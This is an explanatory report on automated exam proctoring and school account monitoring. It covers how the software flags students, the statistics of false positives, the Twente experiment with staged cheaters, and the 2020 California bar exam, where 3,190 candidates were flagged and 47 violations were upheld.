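# Automated Proctoring and Classroom Monitoring of Students: The Evidence and Its Lessons for Behavioral Surveillance AI

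## How remote proctoring and classroom monitoring work

Remote proctoring supervises people taking an exam elsewhere, usually at home, through their own camera, microphone and computer. Classroom monitoring uses software to scan students' school accounts, devices or behavior for signs of danger, rule-breaking or inattention. Universities and licensing bodies pay for remote proctoring to protect exam integrity, while school districts pay for classroom monitoring in the name of safety. In both, software goes through more video or text than any staff could and sends some of it to a person who may act on it. A flag is the software's mark on a moment or session of an exam, and an alert is the notice school staff receive about a student's writing or activity.

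### Ways of supervising an exam from a distance

Browser lockdown is the simplest method and needs no camera. The student takes the exam in a browser that blocks other websites and applications. Respondus, the American company with the largest share of the university market, sells one called LockDown Browser. A locked browser can't stop a student from using a phone or getting help from a friend in the room, so universities often pair it with some form of observation.

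In live remote proctoring, a person watches the student over the webcam during the exam. UAB's *Compare Proctoring Software*, a guide for instructors at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, lists the vendor ProctorU, whose proctors step in when needed and whose system also records the session. Small classes can manage without a vendor's staff by using a Respondus mode in which the instructor watches over an ordinary video call and the company's system doesn't record or flag anything.

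Other institutions record the exam and have someone watch the video afterwards, so no proctor is needed during the exam itself. Automated proctoring reduces the reviewer's work by using software to flag behavior that looks suspicious, so the reviewer can go straight to those moments. Respondus Monitor, an add-on to LockDown Browser, works this way, and the University of Connecticut's *Proctoring Options* (2024), a list for its faculty, recommends it for classes too large for live monitoring. Proctorio, another automated system, runs as a browser extension.

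Many vendors combine automated and human proctoring. ProctorU sells an automated service called Record+ and two services with human proctors, Review+ and Live+, according to the University of Illinois' *ProctorU* page. Honorlock's software alerts a live proctor, who looks at the flagged behavior and decides whether to interrupt. Honorlock also sells voice detection for phrases such as "Hey Siri." ExamSoft makes Examplify, a program common in law schools and bar exams.

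How much the software decides alone is harder to establish. *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems* (Heinrich, 2025) examined the public descriptions of 33 systems and found enough detail to classify 24. Of these, 21 set flags automatically. Three (HirePro, IRIS Invigilation and Proctorstone) advertised some form of automated decision, meaning the software could bar a student from the exam, seriously disrupt it or end it without a human check. Most descriptions did not make clear how much authority the software had. The review relied on vendors' websites and tested none of the products, so these counts reflect what companies advertise.

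### One exam session, step by step

The session begins with an identity check. Typically the student holds an identity card up to the webcam or has a photograph taken, and a person or a program checks the match. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered Examplify for *Watching the watchers* and found that it compares the student's face with a stored photograph, and can repeat the check at intervals during the exam if the administrator chooses. The student then does a room scan, turning the camera around the room to show that nobody else is there. After that, the software restricts the computer to approved resources.

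During the exam the system can capture video, sound, the contents of the screen, keystrokes and mouse movements. Respondus publishes an unusually full account of how it analyzes this data. Computer vision software analyzes the webcam video and produces flags such as "Missing from Frame" or "Different person in Frame." The system also flags a dropped connection, an unplugged webcam or an attempt to switch applications. It records when the student started, saved each answer and finished, and flags an early exit. Many of the flags concern equipment rather than conduct, such as those for poor lighting, a badly angled camera and a slow internet connection.

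The software then combines a session's flags into a suspicion score. Respondus calls this score Review Priority and shows it as low, medium or high, beside a bar that runs from green to red. The company mentions weights and adjustments but gives no values for them. According to McMaster University's *How do I interpret the Respondus LockDown Browser priority report?*, the score reflects the quality of the recording as well as possible violations, so a student can rank high because of a bad webcam. The University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor* warns instructors that tests lasting under a minute are often rated "high," and that dim light or a bright window behind the student can trigger the low face detection flag.

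Instructors can also change the score by choosing a strict, standard or relaxed setting. Respondus advertises that they can do this after the exam, which immediately changes students' scores and rankings. The same recording may therefore put a student near the top of the list or further down, depending on the setting. Proctorio's suspicion score also depends on settings that the exam's organizers choose.

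A person then has to review the session. The University of Michigan's *Respondus Monitor Review Procedure*, written for its nursing school, calls for review within 48 hours and requires faculty or designated staff to check every high-priority session. The reviewer enters "Violation" in the notes, or "Faculty Review" if the case needs a second look, and a faculty member then decides. A suspected violation normally then goes through the institution's ordinary misconduct procedure, which may end in a failed exam or a suspension. The stakes are higher in law, where Burgess and colleagues point out that a student caught cheating is likely to lose the chance to practice, possibly permanently.

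The record of a reviewer's decision matters to anyone who wants to contest it. Heinrich found that the vendors' descriptions give no details about how their systems record these decisions or how long they keep the preliminary data.

### From a school account to the principal or the police

*Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026), a critical legal analysis, reports that Gaggle, one of the most widely used classroom monitoring companies in the United States, serves more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts. GoGuardian, Lightspeed Systems and Securly offer competing products.

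Gaggle connects to students' school-issued Google or Microsoft accounts and scans the emails, documents, chats and images in them. Its software compares the content with a proprietary list of words that covers profanity, self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs. Human moderators review what the software flags and sort it into "violations," "questionable content" and "possible student situations." The last category covers imminent threats such as suicide or violence, and Gaggle contacts school officials about these immediately. If no administrator is available, the report can go to the police. Critics cited by Cai doubt the moderators' reliability, describing them as low-paid contractors expected to get through hundreds of incidents an hour.

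An exam session has a start and an end, and the student usually knows that the camera is on. Gaggle monitors the student's account rather than a device, so it keeps scanning at night and on a family computer whenever the student is logged in. It shows no visible sign that it is running. The company recommends that schools tell families, but many don't. In Cai's view, Gaggle's own figures on whether the alerts make students safer cannot be verified.

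### What the software detects, and how often it can be right

All of these systems detect signs of cheating or danger rather than cheating or danger itself. Designers of exam software assume, as Burgess and colleagues spell out, that students cheat by searching the internet, opening files, or consulting a device, a person or printed notes. The software cannot observe the consulting, so it detects things that tend to go with it, such as a face turned away, a second voice or a change of window. School monitoring software treats a word on a list as a sign that a student intends harm.

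These substitutes, or proxies, can flag innocent behavior and miss real problems. A student may look away to think. Honorlock concedes that automated proctoring can flag coughing, and in *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026), one test-taker describes flags for a passing garbage truck and for children shouting in the street. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) describes suspicion falling on disabled students who fidget, need the restroom or stim (make repetitive calming movements). Respondus tells instructors that "flags aren't cheating." In classroom monitoring, a history essay may contain every word on a list of violent terms. Meanwhile, a student who reads notes taped beside the webcam may produce no flag, and a student in despair may write nothing that matches the list.

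A few statistical terms make it possible to say how well a proxy performs. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the system flags. (The strict, standard and relaxed levels that Respondus labels "sensitivity" are settings, not measurements of this.) Specificity is the share of innocent sessions that the system leaves unflagged. A false positive is a flag or alert on someone who did nothing of the kind the system looks for. The base rate is the share of all sessions or students in which the violation or danger is really present. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and it is what a reviewer with a flagged student's file most needs to know. It follows from the other quantities:

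PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the proportion of all sessions that involve a violation and are flagged. The denominator adds the proportion that are innocent but flagged anyway. When cheating is rare, even a small error rate among the many innocent sessions can produce more false flags than correct ones. If 1 percent of sessions involved cheating, and a system caught every cheat but wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent sessions, only about one in six of its flags would be correct. The same system would be right much more often in a class where half the students cheated. A vendor therefore cannot quote one PPV for all customers, and high sensitivity alone is not enough to judge how likely a flagged student is to be guilty.

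Calculating any of this requires validation, which means testing the system under the conditions in which it is used, on cases where the truth is known. Vendors' figures often measure something else. Heinrich quotes the company Talview as saying that its AI proctoring agent, Alvy, can identify nearly 90 percent of the events that human proctors and its older software both recognize. This figure measures agreement with other detectors. It does not measure how much cheating the humans and the older software missed, or how many innocent students Alvy flags.

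### Growth, retreat and renewed doubt

Computer-based proctoring appeared in the early 2000s. For years afterwards, many students in online courses still took their tests with a human proctor at libraries or testing centers near home, which Hanover Research describes as a regular practice before the pandemic. LisTedTECH, a firm that tracks education technology, recorded peaks in adoption in 2014 and 2017. Its *Proctoring Software* shows almost as many new installations in March 2020, when campuses closed, as in all of 2019.

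In April 2020 about half of the 312 respondents to a poll by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, reported using remote proctoring. For *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2021), Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos searched the websites of 2,155 American and Canadian colleges in November 2020 for the names of the five leading services. They found at least one on 63 percent of the sites. Respondus appeared on 52 percent, ProctorU on 26, Proctorio on 20, Examity on 18 and Honorlock on 8. These figures show that someone at a college used a company's product, but not how many students encountered it. They also probably overstate the use of cameras, since a search for "Respondus" also finds colleges that use only its locked browser. The University of Victoria in Canada, for example, supported LockDown Browser but refused to approve Respondus Monitor or Proctorio.

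Licensing exams also moved online. ExamSoft delivered more than 14 million exams in 2020, including most state bar exams, according to a company presentation by Winn and Bheda (2021) in *Higher Ed and Technology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Burgess and colleagues found that 99 of the 180 law schools they surveyed used ExamSoft's Examplify software.

Some universities rejected remote proctoring or scaled it back. The University of Michigan-Dearborn chose not to use it and put money into faculty development, according to an Inside Higher Ed report relayed by the blogger Christian. Heinrich's institution, Massey University in New Zealand, suspended online proctoring for a year to evaluate it. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* attributes the end of the university's campuswide service to falling use, rising license costs and harm to students' experience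 of learning. The university's business school still kept Proctorio for 2024–25.

Respondus stated in 2025 that hundreds of millions of exams a year use its two products, LockDown Browser and Monitor, while an undated Respondus checklist gives a figure of 50 million proctored exams over twelve months. If both figures are roughly right, most of these exams use a locked browser without automated proctoring. Northern Illinois University similarly buys unlimited use of LockDown Browser but only 200 Monitor seats a year, each covering one student in one course.

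Test-takers may also have grown used to being watched. When Hutchinson and colleagues repeated a 2020 survey in 2024, with 127 people, they found no significant change in the monitoring methods participants had experienced. More than 70 percent now thought the trade-off between privacy and integrity was reasonable, up from 41 percent. The comparison is not very reliable, because nearly three quarters of the 2020 sample were aged 18 to 24, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2024. Reviews of proctoring extensions in Google's Chrome store still averaged about 1.5 stars out of five.

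Generative AI has since reopened the question of whether exams taken at home can be trusted. Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, reports Cornell research on more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, of whom 9 percent said they had used AI to cheat. This figure cannot serve as the base rate in the formula because it counts students rather than exam sessions, and it depends on students admitting to misconduct. Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley mathematician and Fields medalist, says online exams "are now a waste of time," as quoted in Cawley (2026), *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*. He cannot tell which students used AI but has seen average scores on online exams rise sharply, according to *菲尔兹奖得主取消计分作业* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

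In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's university regulator, issued advice on AI and assessment that The Guardian summarized as a call to return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that the advice does not require universities to scrap coursework, and a provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) considers such exams a poor test of students' skills. Meanwhile, proctoring vendors are adding sensors. Rutgers' *September 2026 Respondus Lockdown Training Series* (2026) included a session for instructors on second-camera support and the detection of handheld devices. The session also covered using the tools for in-class assessments and in pop-up testing centers, so students who return to supervised rooms may find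 the software there too.

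## The Twente experiment: does the software catch deliberate cheating?

In an ordinary exam nobody knows for certain who cheated, so nobody can count the cheaters the software missed. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands therefore staged an exam and chose the cheaters themselves. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, which was taken by 30 paid volunteers from the university's 720 undergraduate computer science students. The researchers asked six of them to cheat, five to act nervously but answer honestly, and 19 to behave as they would in any exam. They included the nervous students to see whether restless behavior would produce false positives.

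The test imitated a first-year exam that all the volunteers had already taken, and the marks did not count. Proctorio was one of three systems that SURF, the Dutch universities' technology cooperative, had recommended. Twente had decided early in the pandemic not to rely on online proctoring, but it was still debating whether to adopt Proctorio, and the experiment was meant to inform that debate.

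### How Proctorio scores a session

Proctorio gives each session a suspicion level from 0 to 100, based on metrics and abnormalities. Metrics include sound levels, head and eye movement, and leaving the room, and the instructor can change the weight of each. Abnormalities are departures from the group average, for example in mouse movement or the time a student takes to finish, and the instructor can switch each type on or off. Together these settings form a profile, which the instructor can change before, during or after the exam. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high.

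Because the software compares each student with the group, the same behavior can produce different scores in different classes. A student who often looks down may stand out among classmates who look at the screen, but not in a mathematics exam where everyone is working on paper. The comparison can also miss cheating. When the researchers examined one cheater's results, they found that the student's head and eye movements didn't differ enough from everyone else's to register as abnormal.

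### What the software and the reviewers found

Under the default profile, none of the six cheaters or 24 honest students, including the nervous ones, reached the score of 60 needed to be flagged as suspicious. The software marked individual abnormalities in some cheaters' sessions, but it marked the same kinds in many honest sessions. The highest score among the cheaters was 48, and two honest students scored higher. Three cheaters and several honest students scored in the medium range, so a lower threshold would have given mixed results.

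A university can also review the highest scores regardless of any threshold. Eindhoven University of Technology recommended that staff always check the top 20 percent. Only one of the six cheaters ranked that high, so staff following this rule would not have reviewed the other five.

The researchers then used their knowledge of who had cheated to look for better settings. They built two stricter profiles, one that gave more weight to sound and one that gave more to keystrokes and copying. These moved two more cheaters into the top 20 percent, but they also pushed some honest students past 60. The researchers also tried to design a separate profile for each of the six cheaters. For three of them, no combination of settings put the student in the top 20 percent. This test was far easier for the software than real use would be, because an instructor doesn't know in advance who is cheating.

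Six staff members reviewed the recordings without knowing which students had been asked to cheat. They caught one cheater, the one with the highest score, and wrongly suspected one honest student. They also cleared the two cheaters who had moved up under the stricter profiles.

However, the reviewers used the software's scores to decide how closely to check each recording. They watched a whole recording only if its score was above 30. For scores from 21 to 30 they looked at the peaks that Proctorio had marked, and for lower scores they made a spot check. One cheater scored 13 and two others scored 25, so the reviewers looked less closely at some of the sessions the software had missed. The experiment therefore can't show how well they would have done without the software's guidance. They might not have done much better, since they found full recordings so boring that all of them switched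 to clicking on the highlights. They also complained of blurred room scans and of identity checks in which they couldn't recognize the student.

### How much a test of thirty students can show

The software missed all six cheaters, but a sample this small does not prove that its sensitivity is zero. If the software detects each cheater independently with probability *s*, its true sensitivity, the probability of missing all six is (1 − *s*)^6. A system that caught a third of cheaters would miss all six about 9 percent of the time. The exact 95 percent interval excludes values of *s* that would make this result less than 2.5 percent likely, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/6), or about 46 percent. The same calculation for the 24 honest students gives an upper limit of about 14 percent for the false positive rate.

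| Who judged | Group | Flagged or suspected | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proctorio, default profile | Cheaters | 0 of 6 | 0–46% |
| Proctorio, default profile | Honest students | 0 of 24 | 0–14% |
| Staff reviewers | Cheaters | 1 of 6 | 0.4–64% |
| Staff reviewers | Honest students | 1 of 24 | 0.1–21% |

Bergmans and colleagues put Proctorio's sensitivity "at very close to zero," but six cases are too few to establish that. The figures do make it unlikely that the default settings would catch even half of cheaters like these. They offer little reassurance to honest students, since a false positive rate of 14 percent would mean wrongly flagging 140 of 1,000 honest students. A university would need about 370 honest sessions without a flag to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 percent.

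The software flagged nobody, so its positive predictive value cannot be calculated. The reviewers were right about one of the two students they suspected, but a fifth of the participants were cheating. If only 5 percent of students cheated and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, about one in six of their suspicions would be correct.

Even these wide intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The six cheaters knew who the others were, could discuss their plans, and mostly chose similar approaches, so their attempts were closer to repeated trials of a few methods than to six independent trials.

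The volunteers were also computer science students, who have more technical skill than most test-takers, and the researchers asked the cheaters to concentrate on technical methods. Some may have volunteered because they disliked proctoring and wanted to beat it. With no grade at stake, they may also have been calmer than real cheaters and so harder to spot. All of this would tend to make Proctorio look worse than it would in an ordinary class. But the researchers asked for technical methods because Proctorio had detected almost none of the simpler ones in an earlier, informal trial, so it would be wrong to assume that the software catches less skilled students.

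### The placebo comparison

Most of the volunteers still believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, so Bergmans and colleagues compared online proctoring to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. They thought the software may discourage casual cheating even if it can't detect technical cheating. They suggested that a person watching a small group over unrecorded live video would discourage casual cheating just as well, but they didn't test this.

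Comparing the software to a placebo is a little unfair, because a camera and a locked browser do make some crude forms of cheating easy to notice, and none of the six volunteers tried those. Still, if the software deters students mainly because they overestimate it, the deterrent should weaken as they learn what it misses. Several participants in the 2024 survey by Hutchinson and colleagues indicated that they could get around proctoring tools. The same paper cites a survey by Alessio and colleagues in which 42 percent of students and 23 percent of faculty doubted that proctoring prevents dishonesty.

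### Proctorio's reply

When Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on the experiment in September 2022, Proctorio's spokesperson David Lux referred it to three other studies, which he described as "multi-disciplinary and with a more robust sample size." The implied criticism of Twente's sample size is fair, and Bergmans and colleagues had already made it. But Motherboard found that none of the three studies was a controlled experiment. They used surveys or statistical models to estimate how often students cheat and what they think of proctoring. None tested whether the software catches cheaters, which requires knowing which students cheated, however large the sample.

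Proctorio makes a broader case in its blog post *Setting the Record Straight*, last edited in 2024. The company concedes that online proctoring is not "cheat-proof" and stresses that its software only flags behavior, leaving the decision to the exam's administrator. At Twente, though, the human reviewers also missed five of the six cheaters.

The post's evidence is a finding by Jenelle Conaway, an accounting professor at George Mason University, that students stopped using the answer site Chegg once their exams were proctored. These students couldn't open new windows and knew that someone might review their activity, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the locked browser from that of the monitoring. Either way, it is evidence of deterrence, as is the finding in *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring* (Ravesloot, Donkers and colleagues, 2026) that Dutch medical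 students' scores did not differ significantly between Proctorio and staff supervision.

### Later tests of detection software

Few later tests have used the Twente design. In 2024 Polk State College in Florida tried a much smaller version with one known cheater. Inside Higher Ed reported that Honorlock flagged her only for looking around the room, which had nothing to do with the cheating, and that three attempts to cheat under ProctorU failed. If the session is scored as a whole, Honorlock was correct to flag it because she did cheat, but a reviewer who followed up the flag would have found an innocent explanation and probably closed the case.

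Academic researchers have recently focused mostly on building new detectors. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *A Two-Stage, Object-Centric Deep Learning Framework for Robust Exam Cheating Detection*, trained a model to sort pictures of people in exam rooms into cheating and not cheating. It correctly classified about 95 percent of 6,895 test images. It detected 1,672 of the 1,838 images labeled as cheating and wrongly flagged 152 of the other 5,057, a false positive rate of 3 percent.

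Those figures look far better than Twente's, but they come from an easier test. The model had to reproduce labels from ten public image collections, not find out what a student was really doing. More than a quarter of the test images were labeled as cheating. If only 1 percent were, fewer than one flag in four would be correct at the same error rates. An exam also produces many images of each student, and each is another chance to wrongly flag someone honest. Le and colleagues say that most earlier studies used small, private datasets made in laboratories, often with a few actors staging a narrow range of behavior.

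Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, used data from a real exam in which no cheating was confirmed. The study classed 23 of 52 Turkish programming students as "high-risk" because the exam software had logged prohibited actions, such as leaving the exam window, on at least five of the 25 questions. A model then predicted these labels from the students' activity earlier in the semester. It found 14 of the 23, a reported sensitivity of 60.9 percent. That figure measures how well the model detected the label, not cheating itself, because nobody knows how many of the 23 cheated. Thirteen of them scored 80 or more on the exam and none of the low-risk students did, which gives some reason for suspicion. Akçapınar says that this doesn't validate the labels and that the predictions should not be used for discipline.

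### Do human proctors do better?

A March 2026 report that human proctors miss more than 90 percent of cheating attempts comes from a press release, Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026). Caveon is an exam security company in Utah that testing programs hire to check their defenses. It sends "secret shoppers," trained evaluators who register for a real exam and break the rules according to a script. The release covers more than 100 remote and in-person administrations of professional certification and licensing exams. Proctors missed most attempts in both settings. When they noticed one, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue.

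The method shares one of Twente's main strengths, since the testers know exactly when cheating took place. It also uses real exams and working proctors. But Caveon ran and published the study, and used the same release to promote Observer, its own AI-based alternative to conventional proctoring. The release contains no secret-shopper results for Observer.

The data are also older than the release suggests. Alison Foster gives the same percentages in *When the Secret Shopper Sits for the Exam*, a Caveon page marked 2025, and says the company shared its aggregate results at a conference in 2024. The release describes the exams as American, while Caveon says elsewhere that the work spanned several countries.

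More seriously, Caveon's documents define the 90 percent in three different ways. In the press release, it is the share of attempts that proctors failed to detect. Alison Foster, in *Proctoring*, applies it to engagements in which the shopper broke the rules without being caught. David Foster (2025), in *Why Exam Security has Outgrown Traditional Proctoring*, includes shoppers whom proctors noticed but "merely warned." These measures can differ a lot. In one of Caveon's examples from remote testing, the proctor noticed two of nine violations and gave warnings. The proctor missed 78 percent of the attempts, but the session could count as a complete failure under either of the other definitions.

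Caveon's results, like Twente's, suggest that people watching an exam miss a great deal, and they give no reason to think that a test center solves the problem. But the release doesn't include the number of violations the shoppers attempted, so nobody can calculate an interval like those for Twente. It also has no data on honest candidates. A proctor who challenged everyone would score perfectly on Caveon's test, and the figures would not show the false accusations.

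## California's October 2020 bar exam: how many flags were upheld

The Twente researchers knew who had cheated, but their study had only 30 students. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used automated proctoring on almost 9,000 people on October 5 and 6, 2020. It didn't know who had cheated, but it disclosed how many people were under suspicion at each stage and how many violations it eventually upheld. New York used the same software on the same days and declined to say how many people it flagged.

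California held its bar exam online for the first time because of the pandemic. ExamSoft's software locked the candidate's laptop and recorded video and sound for later analysis. Under the State Bar of California's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020), candidates could not have food, drinks (even water), other people or pets in the room. They also had to keep their faces centered in the webcam's view during nine and a half hours of testing over two days.

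Law deans and the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the software before the exam. Donna Hershkowitz, the State Bar's interim executive director, replied that the software would not decide whether anyone had broken a rule. She promised at least four layers of human review before any final finding, two by ExamSoft's proctoring partners and two by the State Bar. California's chief justice, Cantil-Sakauye (2020), repeated the assurance about human review to the deans four days before the exam.

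### From 3,190 flagged candidates to 47 violations

On December 4 a State Bar manager told the Committee of Bar Examiners, which oversees the exam, that her office was reviewing 3,190 flagged applicants. By the end of the month the State Bar had sent 432 of them notices of a possible violation. When it released the exam results on January 8, 2021, it had affirmed 47 notices and six were still pending, according to the ABA Journal article *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

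| Stage | People | Share of online takers | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% | – |
| Flagged | 3,190 | 36% | 100% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Notice affirmed by January 8 | 47 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Some reports, such as Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020), compare the 3,190 flagged with 9,301 test-takers. The State Bar of California explained when it released the results that this was everyone who took the exam, and 381 of them did not take it online. Using the larger number lowers the share flagged to 34 percent. Upholding all six pending cases would also have made little difference, bringing the total upheld to 53, or 1.7 percent of those flagged.

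The meaning of the 3,190 figure is less clear. Under the published procedure, the software flagged events first, and two rounds of proctors screened them before the State Bar made any decision. News reports treated 3,190 as the number of people the software flagged. But if the State Bar counted only cases the outside proctors had passed on, the software must have flagged even more people.

### Why 1.5 percent is not the software's accuracy

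An upheld notice did not necessarily mean the test taker had cheated. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) lists offenses among the 47, including leaving the camera's view, having an electronic device and having food or drink in the testing area. The State Bar did not publish a breakdown, so the number who got help with their answers could be anywhere from zero to 47.

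A dismissed case also doesn't prove innocence. The State Bar upheld a notice only if it found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, which is a stricter standard than "more likely than not." Some people may have cheated without leaving that much evidence on video, and others may have broken a rule in a way that reviewers thought too trivial to pursue. A spokeswoman attributed some flags to food, drinks and digital clocks, which a proctor at a test center would normally have kept out of the room.

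The largest unknown is how many of the 5,730 people without a flag cheated. The State Bar described its human review as a check on what the software had flagged, so a candidate who cheated without triggering a flag would probably have escaped notice. But in Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021), ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, said a human always reviewed recordings "blindly," without knowing what the software had found. If proctors watched every recording that way, the company could have counted the violations that the software missed, but neither organization's public statements include such a count.

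California's pass rate rose from 50 percent in July 2019 to 60.7 percent in October 2020, but the state Supreme Court had lowered the passing score in between, so the increase doesn't show whether more people cheated. In Texas, which also tested online, the pass rate fell.

These gaps still allow an estimate of the false positive rate. If the 47 were the only violators, then 3,143 of the 8,873 innocent people were flagged, or about 35 percent. If all 432 people who received notices were guilty, the rate would still be about 32 percent. Any violators among the unflagged would push the rate up slightly, because the number of innocent people would be smaller. The estimate would fall much further only if a large share of the people cleared at the first stage had really broken the rules.

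The other measures are much less certain. Positive predictive value would be 1.5 percent if only the 47 were guilty and 13.5 percent if all 432 were. Sensitivity could be almost anything, from 100 percent if the 47 were the only violators to under 9 percent if another 500 people had broken the rules without being flagged. Research on other systems can't provide better estimates, since *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) finds little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating.

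The State Bar argued that a flag is only a request for review. Its admissions director, Amy Nuñez, said that "3,000-plus flags was not alarming" given the number of applicants. That is a fair answer for the 2,758 people who were flagged but never received a notice, since the State Bar has disclosed no harm to them from the flag. It is less convincing as a defense of the software, which flagged more than a third of all candidates and left reviewers with thousands of recordings to check, when almost none of the flags were upheld.

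### How rare cheating produces false flags

If 1 percent of 10,000 exam candidates cheat, software with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent would flag 80 of the 100 cheaters. It would also flag 5 percent of the 9,900 honest candidates, or 495 people. Only 80 of the 575 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of 14 percent.

The table gives the results for the same software at a range of base rates:

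| Share who cheat | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

At these error rates, most flags are correct only when more than about 6 percent of candidates cheat. If a licensing body doesn't know whether the cheating rate is above that level, it can't tell whether a flagged candidate probably cheated.

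When cheating is rare, flagging fewer honest people improves the accuracy of flags much more than catching more cheaters does. If 1 percent of examinees cheat, raising sensitivity from 80 to 100 percent increases the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, only from 14 to 17 percent. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 percent instead increases it to 45 percent.

An honest candidate is more likely to be flagged in a long exam. California's had eight recorded sessions: five essays, two blocks of multiple-choice questions and a practical exercise. If software wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sessions, and each session is independent of the others, 34 percent of honest candidates would receive at least one flag (1 − 0.95^8). That is close to the share California reported, so a false positive rate that looks tolerable for one session could account for nearly all of its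 flags. The actual rate per session may have been higher, because the sessions weren't independent. A faulty microphone, for example, could produce a flag in all eight.

### What happened to the people who received notices

The notices were called Chapter 6 notices, after the part of the admissions rules that covers exam conduct. The State Bar stressed that a notice was not a finding of guilt, and applicants had a chance to respond. But the possible penalties included a zero for a session or the whole exam, and a mark against the applicant in the separate moral character review that every new lawyer must pass.

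Many of the allegations concerned equipment or posture. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against proctoring software, published extracts from the notices. One stated only that "no audible sound was detected." Another accused the candidate of keeping their eyes out of the camera's view for a prolonged period. According to EFF, many owners of Lenovo laptops were flagged because the software couldn't use the built-in microphone, although they had had no trouble with the practice exam.

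Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay. The ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that he said he spent 48 minutes on one support call and two hours on another. In December he received a notice accusing him of using an electronic device during the test. The State Bar's instructions allowed candidates to phone ExamSoft while logging on to a session, but did not explain what to do if the computer failed during an answer.

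In another case, the software marked a Hispanic man as "not present" during sessions he completed. His lawyer, Erin Joyce, blamed its face recognition, and the State Bar later cleared him. ExamSoft called the allegation "highly irregular" because people at the client institution review each file before deciding. A single case can't establish bias, but it shows that a candidate who was present throughout could still receive a notice after human review.

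Candidates had 10 days to reply. Joyce and another defense lawyer, Megan Zavieh, reported that some notices had no date, which left their clients unsure when the 10 days began. In July the State Bar had promised that applicants could request the flagged video to respond, but in December EFF reported that candidates could not see it before their replies were due. Pepperdine Law's *Dean Paul Caron Joins Law Deans in Requesting California Bar to Allow* describes a letter in which California deans asked for that access. By December 30 the State Bar had told Bloomberg Law that people who requested a hearing would be entitled to the video. That helped them prepare for the hearing, but they had already had to answer the original accusation.

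The State Bar also planned to withhold the scores of anyone who contested a finding until all hearings and appeals were over, and to bar them from the February 2021 exam in the meantime. An innocent person could therefore lose months of work by defending themselves. After the deans protested, the State Bar agreed to let people contesting a finding register for February, and said those with passing scores would be told at the same time as everyone else.

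The lawyers and the State Bar disagreed about whether a sanctioned candidate could appeal. An official FAQ described an administrative hearing, followed by appeals to the Committee of Bar Examiners and then the California Supreme Court. In January, Joyce said the State Bar was denying that any appeal existed for the notices it had upheld. The disagreement probably arose because the State Bar divided offenses into "disputable" and "indisputable" ones and allowed hearings only for the first kind. Having a drink in the room was disputable, but leaving the camera's view was not.

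The State Bar of California's *Guidelines Governing the Interpretation and Application of Chapter 6*, revised in June 2025, keeps that distinction. Applicants still get a zero for the session, with no hearing, if they leave the webcam's view during a remote exam or if their video or audio is disrupted because their computer doesn't meet the minimum requirements. For offenses that do qualify for a hearing, the State Bar must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, but its own staff sit on the panel and the applicant's lawyer may advise but not speak.

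By January 8 the State Bar had dropped 379 of the 432 notices, or 88 percent. Joyce claimed that it had sent them without anyone reviewing the files, to save time. The State Bar said that staff had reviewed the flagged videos first and that managers had then reviewed those that led to notices again. It had promised four layers of review only for final findings, so it could send a notice after fewer. Even if staff did review the videos first, the State Bar later dropped more than eight of the cases that passed that review for every one it upheld. Joyce said her cleared clients were relieved. One woman, already a practicing lawyer elsewhere, still called the accusation insulting and insisted on anonymity because she feared it would damage her career.

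### New York, Texas and Florida

New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, or 0.25 percent. At that rate, California would have pursued about 23 people instead of 432. By January, New York had closed nine of its cases without further action and had four pending. Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to its 1,116 remote candidates, under 1.8 percent. Florida's board of bar examiners would not give a number for its 2,186 candidates, but its director said staff had reviewed every flagged video and that only "a relatively small number" needed further inquiry.

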